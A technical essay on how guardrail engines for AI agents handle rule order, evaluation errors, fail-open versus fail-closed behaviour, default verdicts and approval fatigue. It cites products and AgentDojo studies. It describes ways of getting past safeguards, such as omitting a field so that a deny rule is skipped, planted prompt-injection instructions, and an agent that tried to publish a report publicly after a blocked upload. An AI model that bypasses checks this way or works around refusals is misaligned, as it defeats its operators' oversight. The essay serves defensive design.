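Sill controls what visiting AI agents may do on a merchant's website. According to Sill's *Policy engine*, Sill checks rules in order and stops at the first one a request fails, but it still logs each skipped rule and marks it as not run. The log described in NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* lists only the checks that ran and flags whether each one stopped the request, so a reader has to compare the log with the configuration to find out which checks did not run.

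The markers make it clear that a skipped rule did not pass the request, but they can't show whether the rule would have denied it. Sill's documentation still says that they keep the record complete. Markers are quick to write, which suits Sill's engine because it has a strict limit on processing time.

ai-tool-guard evaluates every rule before it settles on the strictest verdict. Its record of the decision lists all the matching rules, so a developer can count each rule's matches accurately and see every reason for a denial. Rules have priority numbers that determine the order in which they run, but that order can't save any time by stopping early. This could be expensive if the rules include slow lookups, because ai-tool-guard allows a rule to query an outside service and runs that query even when an earlier rule has already denied the call.

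Wazuh Lumen, which inspects what people send to AI services from their computers, combines early stopping with full evaluation. According to Wazuh's *Policy model*, it starts with access rules based only on facts such as the user, device and application. If one of these rules denies the request, checking stops. Otherwise, Lumen runs all the rules that examine the content and takes the most severe action any of them requires: block, redact or log.

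Lumen has to find every content match because it combines redactions. If a prompt contains both a password and a card number, stopping at the first match could redact one and send the other. Stopping early doesn't cause this problem when the device is denied, because the prompt isn't sent. The log then can't show whether the prompt contained a password, but Lumen also avoids inspecting text it doesn't need to read.

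The three-check engine could similarly divide its checks by running time. It would run the text pattern and the database lookup on every call, and the classifier only if both passed. The average time would rise from 781.21 to 781.26 ms, and if a call failed both quick checks, the engine would report both problems to the agent at once. The classifier might still deny the agent's next attempt.

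## When a rule cannot be evaluated

The proof that rule order doesn't matter assumes that every rule returns an answer, but a rule can fail to return one. The call may lack a field that the rule reads. The rule may contain an invalid expression, such as a comparison between a number and text. A service that the rule consults may be unreachable or respond too late. The engine may also be unable to parse the call. An engine fails closed if it blocks the call in these cases, and fails open if it lets the call through.

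The model writes the call, so it can cause some of these failures by leaving out a field or writing a command too long to parse. An attacker who has misled the model may therefore be able to get past a rule by making its evaluation fail.

### A payment without an amount

Suppose an agent pays invoices with a tool called `pay_invoice`, which takes an invoice number, a recipient and an optional amount. If the amount is missing, the tool pays the full balance. A first-deny-wins engine with an allow default has two rules:

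1. Deny `pay_invoice` if the amount is above $1,000
2. Deny `pay_invoice` if the recipient isn't an approved supplier

The agent tries to pay a $4,000 invoice but omits the amount from the call. Rule 1 has no amount to compare with $1,000, so it returns an error. The engine could skip the rule, deny the call immediately, or record the error and deny the call at the end if no other rule has denied it.

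| Response to the error | Approved supplier | Unapproved supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the rule | Allow | Deny: recipient not approved |
| Deny at once | Deny: amount missing | Deny: amount missing |
| Continue, then deny | Deny: amount missing | Deny: recipient not approved |

Skipping the rule sends an approved supplier $4,000, four times the limit. The other two responses block the payment whoever the recipient is.

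To see that this holds for any list of deny rules, let D_i be the calls that rule i denies and E_i the calls on which it fails. The engine then denies these calls:

skip: D_1 ∪ … ∪ D_n

deny at once, or continue and then deny: (D_1 ∪ E_1) ∪ … ∪ (D_n ∪ E_n)

If the engine skips rules that it cannot evaluate, it allows a call on which one rule fails unless another rule denies it. The order of the rules does not change which calls are allowed, as long as each rule fails on the same calls wherever it is placed. Timeouts may not meet this condition, because a lookup that fails now may succeed a second later.

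Checking the remaining rules takes longer, but it can give the agent a more useful reason for the refusal. If the supplier is also unapproved, an agent told only that the amount is missing will add it and be refused again.

### Why skipping is safe only for allow rules

A deny default doesn't make it safe to skip a deny rule. Suppose a first-match engine denies any call that no rule matches, and has these rules:

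1. Deny `pay_invoice` if the amount is above $1,000
2. Allow `pay_invoice`

If the engine skips rule 1 because the amount is missing, rule 2 allows the payment before the default can apply. If the list instead contained only a rule allowing payments up to $1,000, the engine would skip that rule and the default would deny the payment.

The same asymmetry appears under deny-overrides with a deny default, where the engine allows the calls in A \ D, those that match an allow rule and no deny rule. Skipping an allow rule can only shrink A, so it never permits anything new, but skipping a deny rule can shrink D, which may permit more calls. Rules that require a person's confirmation belong with deny rules here, because skipping one can remove that confirmation.

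SecureAuth's gateway, which checks agents' tool calls, applies the first rule that matches a call and denies the call if no rule matches. On an older page, SecureAuth says the gateway skips rules with invalid conditions and calls this failing closed. Elsewhere on the same page, it says deny rules still deny when their conditions fail. The difference matters in one of the page's examples, where one rule denies pull requests (proposed code changes) into the main branch and a later rule allows everything for trusted agents. If a trusted agent's call omits the target branch and the gateway skips the deny rule, the later rule allows the call.

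SecureAuth's *Access Policies*, a newer version, resolves the contradiction. The gateway skips an allow rule it cannot evaluate, but it denies the request if it cannot evaluate a deny rule.

### Errors in XACML

XACML returns "Indeterminate" when it can't evaluate a rule. Draft pseudocode from 2002 on an OASIS mailing list shows how a combining method can take the failed rule's effect into account. Under permit-overrides, the result is Permit if any rule evaluates to Permit. If none does, a failed permit rule makes the result Indeterminate, even if another rule denies the request, because the failed rule might have overridden that denial.

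Under deny-overrides, a failed deny rule makes the result Indeterminate even if another rule permits the request, but a failed permit rule doesn't affect the result if a working one grants the request. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* refers to three versions of the Indeterminate result, Indeterminate{D}, Indeterminate{P} and Indeterminate{DP}, for errors that might have hidden a denial, a permission or either. One participant in the OASIS discussions observed that a policy containing only deny rules can't produce a permission. An error in such a policy can therefore hide only a denial.

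Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, a page for an authorization product, doesn't distinguish failed permit rules from failed deny rules. In its summary, deny-overrides returns Indeterminate if any decision is Indeterminate and none is "Deny". Read literally, this would let a failed permit rule turn another rule's valid Permit into Indeterminate.

A guardrail engine still has to decide how to handle an Indeterminate result, since it isn't a verdict. Treating it as a denial gives the "continue, then deny" response in the payment example. According to another OASIS message, permit-overrides could return Indeterminate in XACML 2.0 but deny-overrides never did, and the committee removed this "anomaly" in version 3.0.

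XACML also has methods that return only "Permit" or "Deny", which Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* presents as a way to hide Indeterminate results. One of them, permit-unless-deny, is XACML's counterpart to first-deny-wins. It returns "Deny" only if a rule does, so it fails open: if a deny rule cannot be evaluated and no other rule denies, the result is "Permit".

### Cedar and Redpanda

Cedar ignores policies that fail to evaluate, including those that forbid. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, its developers debated other ways of handling errors and left room to add them, but the comment doesn't include their arguments. One likely reason for skipping these policies is that a mistake in one could otherwise deny unrelated requests, which would be a serious problem in a service with many policy authors.

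Cedar relies on validation to make such errors rare. Developers can supply a schema that lists the types of user, resource and attribute, and Cedar checks policies against it. *How We Built Cedar* states that validated policies never cause type errors at run time if requests also conform to the schema. Without validation, a misspelled attribute can disable a prohibition. Cedar's security guide lists skip-on-error among the rules that developers must understand to write correct policies.

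The application that calls Cedar can be stricter, because each response identifies the policies that failed and describes their errors, according to Cedar's documentation. The blog One Cloud Please suggests that developers might override an "allow" when the response contains any errors. This is stricter than necessary, because a failed permit can't have caused an improper "allow". An application could instead look up the failed policies and override the "allow" only if at least one is a forbid.

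Redpanda also uses Cedar policies but denies a request if evaluating a forbid policy causes an error. Reading a tag that an agent doesn't have causes such an error, so if Redpanda's export-control policy read the "itar" tag without first checking that it exists, it would deny access to every untagged agent, the opposite of what its author wanted. Redpanda therefore prevents users from saving a policy that reads a tag without this check.

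### When a guard hides the problem

A guard checks that a field exists before the rule reads it. In SecureAuth's language, `has(request.args.amount)` is true if the call includes an amount. A developer might use it to stop the payment rule from failing:

`has(request.args.amount) && request.args.amount > 1000`

The `&&` means "and", and the engine doesn't evaluate the right side if the left is false, so a missing amount makes the condition false instead of causing an error. The deny rule then doesn't match, and the payment goes through if another rule or the default allows it. The effect is the same as skipping the rule, but the engine logs no error.

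For this rule, the condition should match a missing amount:

`!has(request.args.amount) || request.args.amount > 1000`

The `!` means "not" and `||` means "or", so the rule denies any payment that either omits the amount or exceeds the limit.

Which form is right depends on the field. An agent with no "itar" tag is presumably not subject to export controls, so Redpanda's rule should ignore it. Redpanda's stricter example forbids access unless an agent has a classification tag with the value "public", so an agent without the tag stays inaccessible. Whoever writes a deny rule has to decide what a missing field means, and that depends on what the tool does without it.

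Claude Code makes this choice for the user in rules that match a tool's input parameters. According to Anthropic, such a rule never matches a parameter that the model omits. A rule that denies Opus subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) therefore doesn't match a call that doesn't specify a model, even if the subagent then uses Opus.

### Faulty rules and untrusted files

An engine can catch an invalid rule before receiving any calls. Hoop refuses to start if a rule contains a malformed text pattern, and its error message names the rule and the connection it belongs to. Hoop's reference guide argues that this refusal alerts the operator who wrote the rule, while "a silent skip reaches nobody at all". Because one bad pattern stops the whole process, Hoop also has a command that checks a configuration before deployment.

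Claude Code keeps running when a rule contains an unusable pattern. If the pattern is a file path in a deny or ask rule, the rule still applies to that exact path, but an allow rule with an unusable pattern approves nothing.

On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI ignores every policy in the standard folder for administrators' policies unless the root account owns the folder and ordinary users cannot write to it. This prevents a user from adding an allow rule there that outranks all other rules, but it also removes the administrator's denials. A mistake with file permissions could therefore let a user's allow rule approve a command that the administrator had forbidden.

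Gemini CLI could instead keep the folder's deny rules and ignore its allow rules, much as Claude Code applies only the restrictions from a project that the user hasn't yet trusted. This would help after an honest mistake, but not against an attacker, who could delete the deny rules. Refusing to start would protect against both, but work would stop until somebody repaired the folder.

### Calls the engine cannot read

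Hoop labels a database statement `unknown` if it can't determine what the statement does. For example, a command that runs a stored procedure gives the procedure's name, but the code is in the database. In a test on 20,391 statements from PostgreSQL's test suite, Hoop could read 99.3 per cent. Hoop describes the other 151 as failing closed, but they are blocked only if the operator has a rule or an outside policy that denies `unknown`. Otherwise, Hoop forwards them.

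An operator can also configure a rule that protects a particular table to deny statements whose tables Hoop can't identify. Without that option, the rule doesn't match a statement with an empty list of tables, even though the list may be empty only because Hoop couldn't read the statement.

Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a shell command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. For example, an allow rule for `npm *` doesn't approve `npm test &&`, because nothing follows the `&&`. Asking is a compromise between blocking harmless commands and running unreadable ones, although the user may not understand a 10,000-character command either. Claude Code's file tools are stricter and refuse an operation if they can't work out where a path leads, for example because symbolic links form a loop.

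Asking for approval also works only if someone is there to answer. When Gemini CLI runs without a user, it treats "ask" as "deny", so it still fails closed.

### Failed hooks in Claude Code

Claude Code is much more permissive when a hook script fails, although developers often use these scripts to block dangerous calls. By default, if a hook crashes, can't start or times out, the call continues through the normal permission checks. Anthropic warns that a wrong file path can stop a policy hook from running, and that developers shouldn't rely on a stalled hook to block anything.

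The remaining permission checks may not help if a hook fails. For users who want to run most shell commands without prompts, Anthropic suggests allowing the whole shell tool and adding a hook to reject the exceptions. If that hook crashes, the allow rule approves the commands the hook was supposed to reject, unless another rule stops them. This is the same problem as the skipped denial in the first-match example.

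Claude Code interprets a hook's result using its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Code 2 blocks the call. Code 0 reports success, but the hook can still return a written decision to deny the call. Any other code normally counts as an error that doesn't block anything. This includes code 1, which most programs use to report failure, so a developer who follows that convention can write a guard that never blocks a call.

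Since Claude Code version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to "block" for hooks that run a command or contact a web address. A crash, a timeout, invalid output or a failed web request then blocks the tool call. For other hooks, the result depends on the type. The call continues if a hook relies on an MCP server that isn't connected, but Claude Code blocks the call if a function supplied through Anthropic's developer kit times out.

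On Windows, the default can also depend on whether Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style commands, is installed. Without it, some command hooks block the call when they fail. Installing Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, can change that behavior. Setting `onFailure` removes this dependence.

### When the checker is down

The main argument for failing open is that failing closed turns an outage of the checker into an outage of the agent. The risk grows with the number of outside services that the rules depend on. If every call requires responses from five independent services, each available 99.9 per cent of the time, all five are available together about 99.5 per cent of the time (0.999^5). In a 30-day month, an engine that fails closed would then block calls for about 3.6 hours, compared with about 43 minutes if it used only one of the services.

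A faulty check can also block the work needed to repair it. yurukusa's *Claude Code Hooks FAQ*, an unofficial guide, defends the default by arguing that a buggy hook shouldn't block every operation. yurukusa's *Hook Exit Codes* warns that a syntax error in a hook written for Bash, a common command shell, can lock an entire session. Bash returns code 2 for a syntax error, which Claude Code treats as a deliberate denial. If the hook covers every tool, the agent can't fix the script, so a person has to. A misspelled path, by contrast, usually lets every call through.

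These are good reasons to make failures less frequent and limit their effects, but not to skip deny rules on dangerous calls. An attacker may be able to cause the failure, for example by omitting a field. Even an accidental outage can last long enough for an agent to make many payments that a working rule would have stopped.

An engine can limit the effect of an outage by checking the tool's name before it consults a service. If the supplier database is offline, the engine then needs to stop only payments, and the agent can keep reading files. Developers can also choose whether each check fails open or closed. A hook that enforces a formatting style can allow the call when it fails, while one that limits payments should block it.

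A shorter timeout helps too. Anthropic's default for command and web hooks on tool calls is 600 seconds, so a stalled hook can delay a call for ten minutes before letting it through. If the limit were a few seconds and a failed check blocked the call, the agent would get a refusal quickly. The refusal message should state that the check failed, so the agent can try again later instead of looking for another way to make the payment.

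Failing open can be reasonable when another check follows. Hoop can query Open Policy Agent before and after a resource-intensive analysis. If the first query returns no answer, Hoop lets the statement continue because the second query must still approve it. If the second query returns no answer, Hoop denies the statement when the operator has configured it to fail closed.

The policy also needs to distinguish a clean result from a missing one. Hoop gives each analysis a status, and only `ok` and `cached` mean the analysis produced a result. A policy that checks only for an empty list of findings would treat a statement with no personal data the same as one that Hoop couldn't analyse because the service was down.

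Developers can test what happens when a check fails by breaking it on purpose. Anthropic suggests setting `onFailure` to "block" and, with the hook's script missing, asking Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls`. Claude Code should refuse to run the command, which it would run without the setting.

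## Allow by default or deny by default

A first-deny-wins engine that has only deny rules must allow any call that no rule denies, because otherwise nothing would ever run. An engine that denies by default therefore needs allow rules, and a way to decide the outcome when an allow rule and a deny rule match the same call.

### Two independent choices

The default and the conflict method are separate choices. The coding agent's list from the first section allows `git *` and `git push origin docs`, and denies `git push *` and `rm *`. Of the five calls in that example, these would run:

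| | Allow by default | Deny by default |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | "git status", "curl" | "git status" |
| Allow-overrides | "git status", both uploads, "curl" | "git status", both uploads |

Changing the default affects only "curl", which matches no rule. Changing the conflict method affects only the two uploads.

With A and D again standing for the calls that allow rules and deny rules match, the engine allows:

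deny-overrides, allow default: everything outside D

deny-overrides, deny default: A \ D

allow-overrides, allow default: everything outside D \ A

allow-overrides, deny default: A

An operator who wants a list of approved tools, plus prohibitions that no approval can cancel, needs deny-overrides with a deny default, as in Cedar.

### Why the baseline shouldn't be a rule

An operator might try to deny by default by adding a rule that denies `*`. Under deny-overrides, D then contains every call, so A \ D is empty and the agent can do nothing. Moving the rule to the end of the list doesn't help. A real default avoids this because the engine applies it only when no rule matches.

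Under first-match evaluation, a catch-all deny rule does work if it comes last. For read-only access, SecureAuth recommends allowing tools whose names begin with `list_`, `get_` and similar prefixes, then denying everything else on the server. But SecureAuth puts new deny rules at the top of the list unless the operator chooses another position. An operator who writes the allow rules first, then adds the catch-all without moving it, would block the reads too.

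A catch-all denial also works under allow-overrides, and Microsoft recommends this combination, but a broad allow rule then overrides any narrower denial. Suppose an operator wants an agent to use a database but not delete from it, so one rule allows `db_*` and another denies `db_delete`. Both rules match a call to `db_delete`, and the allow rule wins, so the agent can still delete.

| Set-up | `db_read` | `db_delete` | `send_email` |
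|---|---|---|---|
| "deny_all" rule, deny-overrides | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| "deny_all" rule, allow-overrides | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Deny default, deny-overrides | Allow | Deny | Deny |

Microsoft's advice fixes the problem in the first row but loses the prohibition on deleting. Only the third set-up does what the operator wants.

The toolkit's Rust package has no field for the default verdict. According to Microsoft's published source code, its engine goes through the rules in order and returns "allow" if none of them decides. An operator who wants to deny by default has to end the list with a rule that denies `*`, and the default then depends on nobody moving or deleting that rule.

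### Saltzer and Schroeder's argument

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the classic case for denying by default in 1975, in a list of design principles for protecting information on shared computers. They called this principle "fail-safe defaults" and traced it to a suggestion that E. Glaser had made ten years earlier. The argument has three premises:

1. In a large system, the people who decide on access will give some objects too little thought.
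2. If access requires explicit permission, a mistake tends to refuse access, which people quickly notice.
3. If access is open unless a rule excludes it, a mistake tends to grant access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that denying permission by default is safer. Their argument assumes that a wrongful refusal does little harm, since they called it "a safe situation". They offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one may still be sound if somebody has checked the reason for breaking it.

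The three premises describe people sharing a computer. They need testing again when the user is an agent.

### Seventeen unreviewed tools

The first premise fits agents well because their tools can change without anyone editing the policy. Suppose an agent has 40 tools. The operator has denied 10, approved 25 and not yet reviewed the other 5. Someone then connects an MCP server that adds 12 more.

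| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 40 | 52 |
| Unreviewed tools | 5 | 17 |
| Callable with an allow default | 30 | 42 |
| Callable with a deny default | 25 | 25 |

An allow default lets the agent call all 17 unreviewed tools immediately, while a deny default blocks each one until somebody approves it. This assumes that the rules name tools exactly, since an allow rule for `get_*` could cover new tools that nobody has reviewed. Under an allow default, each new server adds to what the agent can call, even if the operator never edits a rule.

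*Bounded Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that policies miss cases. The experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, travel and banking tasks with text planted in its data to misdirect it. The harmful call was inserted directly, so the model had no chance to resist the attack. Attacks succeeded despite the policy in 18 of 609 task-attack pairs. In four of those 18, the policy omitted a combination of actions it should have covered.

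The other 14 succeeded because the harmful action was the same type as one the task required. For example, a policy that lets an agent write to a bank account for a legitimate task may also let it alter a scheduled payment for an attacker. A deny default doesn't help here because a rule already allows the call.

### Who notices a refusal?

The second premise is weaker for agents. A person who can't open a file will probably complain, but an agent may try something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for other paths after a denial. The operator may see only that a task took longer or produced a worse result.

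Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A separate check blocked the attempt. An agent could respond to a policy refusal in the same way, though the failed upload wasn't caused by one.

A deny default limits these detours to approved tools, so the refusal remains fairly safe even if nobody notices it. But useful tools may stay blocked for months unless the operator finds out. The error message in LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* shows when the "default action" denied a tool. An operator could count these messages separately and review the tools that agents request most often.

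The third premise holds at least as well for agents as for people. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent summarising a user's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. An unprotected agent can forward the inbox and still deliver the summary, leaving the user with no sign that anything went wrong.

Even researchers looking for attacks can miss some. In the AgentDojo tests reported in *NOMOS*, nine workspace runs with a Llama model included deletions that an attacker had ordered, but the benchmark's own measure didn't count these as successful attacks.

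A faulty deny rule can also go unnoticed. SecureAuth warns that a rule naming a tool that doesn't exist never matches anything, so the call it should stop reaches the allow rule below it. The deny rule still looks like it works in the policy editor. A misspelled allow rule would leave the tool blocked, giving anyone who tried to use it a reason to look for the mistake.

### What a refusal costs

Whether a refusal is really "a safe situation" depends on the work it interrupts. Let p be the probability that a call to an unreviewed tool is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful call through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. The average cost per call is then:

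allow: pH

deny: (1 − p)B

Denying is cheaper when

p > B / (B + H)

If blocking a harmless payment costs $20 in lost time and allowing a fraudulent one costs $20,000, denial is cheaper whenever more than about 0.1 per cent of calls are harmful. For a weather lookup whose worst outcome costs $1, with the same $20 cost for blocking a harmless call, the threshold is about 95 per cent. It therefore makes sense to use different defaults for tools that read harmless data and tools that send, pay or delete.

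The default also matters only when calls reach it. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes Tool-Guard, in which a validator accepts an agent's proposed action unless it finds a problem. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the validator instead rejected actions by default, and attack success stayed near zero. Presumably the validator usually reached a definite answer, so its default rarely mattered. In the 52-tool example, by contrast, a third of the tools depend on the default.

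### The Progent experiments

Progent denies tool calls by default and checks forbid rules before allow rules. For each task, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules for the tools and arguments that the task seems to require. When Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, with a suggestion to try other tools or arguments.

Some tasks need more permissions as they go along. In the email example, the agent starts with permission to search for one message. That message contains a to-do list, which shows that the agent also has to read other emails and post a summary on Slack. The model then proposes a new policy, and a solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, compares it with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

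A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. Adding permission to post on Slack needs approval, but limiting those posts to the user's own account doesn't. A planted instruction might trick the model into proposing permission to email the attacker, but that change would need approval too.

Shi and colleagues compared several settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
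| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| All updates approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Agents completed about as many tasks under the automatic settings as without a defence. Approving every update did better than freezing the initial policy, perhaps because many updates narrow the policy once the agent has learned more. Rejecting every expansion was the most secure of the automatic settings. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent.

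These results depend on the deny default. If a policy contains only allow rules, an allow default permits every call and provides no defence. Progent also writes a new list for each task, so the experiments don't show that a single fixed list, like the 25 approved tools in the earlier example, would work as well. With a fixed list, an email tool approved for one task would remain available to an attacker during another.

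*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that planted text might cause an update to relax the rules. The solver can detect when an update permits more actions, but not whether the user would want that.

The paper on Progent also overstates one guarantee. An organisation can place a fixed policy ahead of the one written for the task, and the paper claims that the two together never allow more than the fixed policy does alone. This holds only for calls that the fixed policy explicitly forbids. If no rule in the fixed policy matches a call, the task policy decides, and it can allow a call that the fixed policy alone would have blocked by default. Progent relies on this behaviour. In the AgentDojo tests,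 the fixed policy approved only harmless read-only tools, so the task policy had to allow any others that a task required. An engine that combines several policies therefore has to apply the default once, after the last policy, and an organisation needs a deny rule for anything that must stay blocked.

### Does an allow list stop useful work?

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences on 76 AgentDojo tasks. One uses a model to choose the relevant tools before the agent starts and removes the rest, which amounts to an allow list for each task.

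| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's request during the task | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier that looks for planted instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Allow list of tools chosen by a model | 6.5% | 69.7% |

Agents completed 67.1 per cent of the tasks without a defence, so the allow list did not measurably reduce useful work. Under attack, they completed slightly more tasks with the list (56.1 per cent) than without it (51.0 per cent).

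Shi and colleagues found that agents completed fewer tasks with this method than with Progent, and that more attacks succeeded. They attribute this to the method ignoring tool arguments, so it can only allow or block the email tool as a whole.

The agent in this method knows from the start which tools it has, so it can plan around the gaps. An agent that discovers a refusal halfway through may already have started work it can't finish. Gemini CLI avoids this for tools that a rule denies outright by hiding them from the model, according to its *Policy engine*. An engine with a deny default could similarly hide the 17 unreviewed tools.

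Attack success is a poor measure of the policy alone, because a model may ignore planted instructions on its own. Shi and colleagues found that only 6.8 per cent of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with no defence. *Sapien* proposes a stricter test that assumes an attacker controls the agent and checks whether the policy would allow any route to the attacker's goal. A policy that passes this test would still protect an agent if its developer switched to a model that follows planted instructions more often.

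### Asking as a third default

An engine can also ask a person about calls that no rule matches. In the 52-tool example, 25 tools would run freely, 10 would stay blocked, and the engine would ask someone to decide on each call to the other 17. The task can then continue even if nobody has reviewed all 17 tools in advance.

Claude Code originally worked this way for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but points out that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

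Docker offers four modes for its agents, each with its own default for calls that no rule has decided. The verdict also depends on whether Docker Agent labels the call safe, destructive or unknown.

| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Balanced | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Restricted | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Autonomous | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The "safe" label covers certain shell commands and any tool whose description marks it as read-only. If Docker Agent takes that description from the server that supplies the tool, the author of a new server can influence which of its 12 tools run without a prompt. An operator who doesn't trust the author should use the strict mode or deny the server's tools until someone reviews them.

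When no user is present to approve or reject a call marked "ask", the engine has to allow or deny it. Gemini CLI denies the call. Docker's restricted mode, designed for unattended agents, denies anything it hasn't labelled safe. Allowing the call instead would give an agent more freedom when it is unsupervised.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier instead of the user to approve or block calls. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the session ends if there is no user to ask. This stops an agent from trying one blocked action after another, but it also leaves any remaining harmless work unfinished.

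### Approval fatigue

Asking the user for permission works only if the user reads the prompt. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later reported 97 per cent. These high rates don't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look more closely at a plan than at a single command.

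Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. During a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default on several plans. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Developers might do better than 13.6 per cent on code they care about, but they also see far more prompts.

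Independent studies have similar findings, though none measures quite the same thing. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, though better code could explain some of this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

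Many prompts also give people too little information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt hadn't made the effect clear. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` runs whatever is in that script, which the prompt doesn't show.

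In the payment example, suppose 1 per cent of calls to an unreviewed payment tool are fraudulent and the costs are the same as before. Allowing every call costs an average of $200 per call, and denying every call costs $19.80. If a person reviews each call but catches only 13.6 per cent of the fraudulent ones and approves all the others, asking costs $172.80 per call plus the person's time. With an inattentive reviewer, an ask default is therefore much closer to an allow default than to a deny default.

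Asking reviewers for approval less often could help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval designs with simulated reviewers on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks. The agents completed all of them with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. In a separate simulation of tired reviewers, fewer prompts improved security only if the remaining ones covered the dangerous calls. The best policy changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so these results don't give a target number of prompts.

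Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles was that protection should be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. A default that produces hundreds of prompts a day violates this principle, even if each prompt is justified on its own.

### How broad allow rules undo the default

People who tire of approval prompts often write an allow rule, and a broad enough rule makes a deny default ineffective. Under deny-overrides with a deny default, the engine allows A \ D, the calls that match an allow rule and no deny rule. If A contains every call, the configured deny default never applies, and the engine allows everything outside D, exactly as it would with an allow default.

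By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules such as `python:*`, which permits nearly anything because a Python program can run other commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

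*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which choosing "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent can do. A user who approves the whole new MCP server after the third prompt has allowed 12 tools after seeing three calls.

Auto mode ignores allow rules that Anthropic recognises as permitting arbitrary code, so commands that match them go to the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to ignore is bound to be incomplete. The list is a deny list for allow rules, so it has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder described. If Anthropic overlooks a dangerous rule, commands that match it skip the classifier.

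A better response to approval fatigue is to make narrow approval as easy as broad approval. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" covered a limited set of actions or resources instead of a whole tool. Participants used the option more often than in the ordinary design, but each approval permitted less. This reduces the number of prompts while keeping most calls subject to the default.

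### What products do before anyone writes a rule

Many operators never change a product's settings, so the default it ships with can matter more than the one its documentation recommends. Some products also treat an empty policy differently from one that has rules but none that match.

| Product | No policy, or a new installation | Policy loaded, but no rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| SecureAuth | Allow, through a preinstalled rule | Deny |
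| Microsoft's Rust package | Allow | Allow |
| AI Agent Assembly | Deny | Allow, if the call passes every check |
| LiteLLM | Depends on the configuration | Allow or deny, as the operator chooses |

Microsoft's Rust engine allows everything until the application loads a policy. Even with a policy loaded, it still allows some actions that the policy doesn't mention. The sample policy in Microsoft's tests allows `data.read` and `data.write`, and denies shell commands. The engine refuses `data.delete` because it belongs to the same group as the two approved actions, but it allows `admin.delete`, which no rule mentions.

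AI Agent Assembly takes the opposite approach and denies every call if it finds no policy, giving the reason "no policy — fail-closed". This protects an operator whose policy file is missing. But once a policy exists, any call that passes all seven checks goes ahead, so a policy with very few restrictions could permit far more than having no policy.

LiteLLM lets the operator choose the default, and its sample configuration denies by default. In its example, an agent's weather tool matches none of the rules, so the request fails. This may annoy someone who copies the sample, but the failure immediately shows them which tool they need to approve.

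A policy can also allow by default when a list within it is empty. In one class in Microsoft's Python toolkit, the field for allowed tools permits every tool if it is empty. If an operator removes the last name from the field to take away an agent's remaining tool, the agent gains access to all tools.

Every new organisation on SecureAuth's gateway starts with a rule called "Allow all" so that agents work immediately. Until someone edits or deletes it, the deny default never applies. An operator who adds an allow rule for read-only tools hasn't restricted anything, because "Allow all" still permits calls to tools that write.

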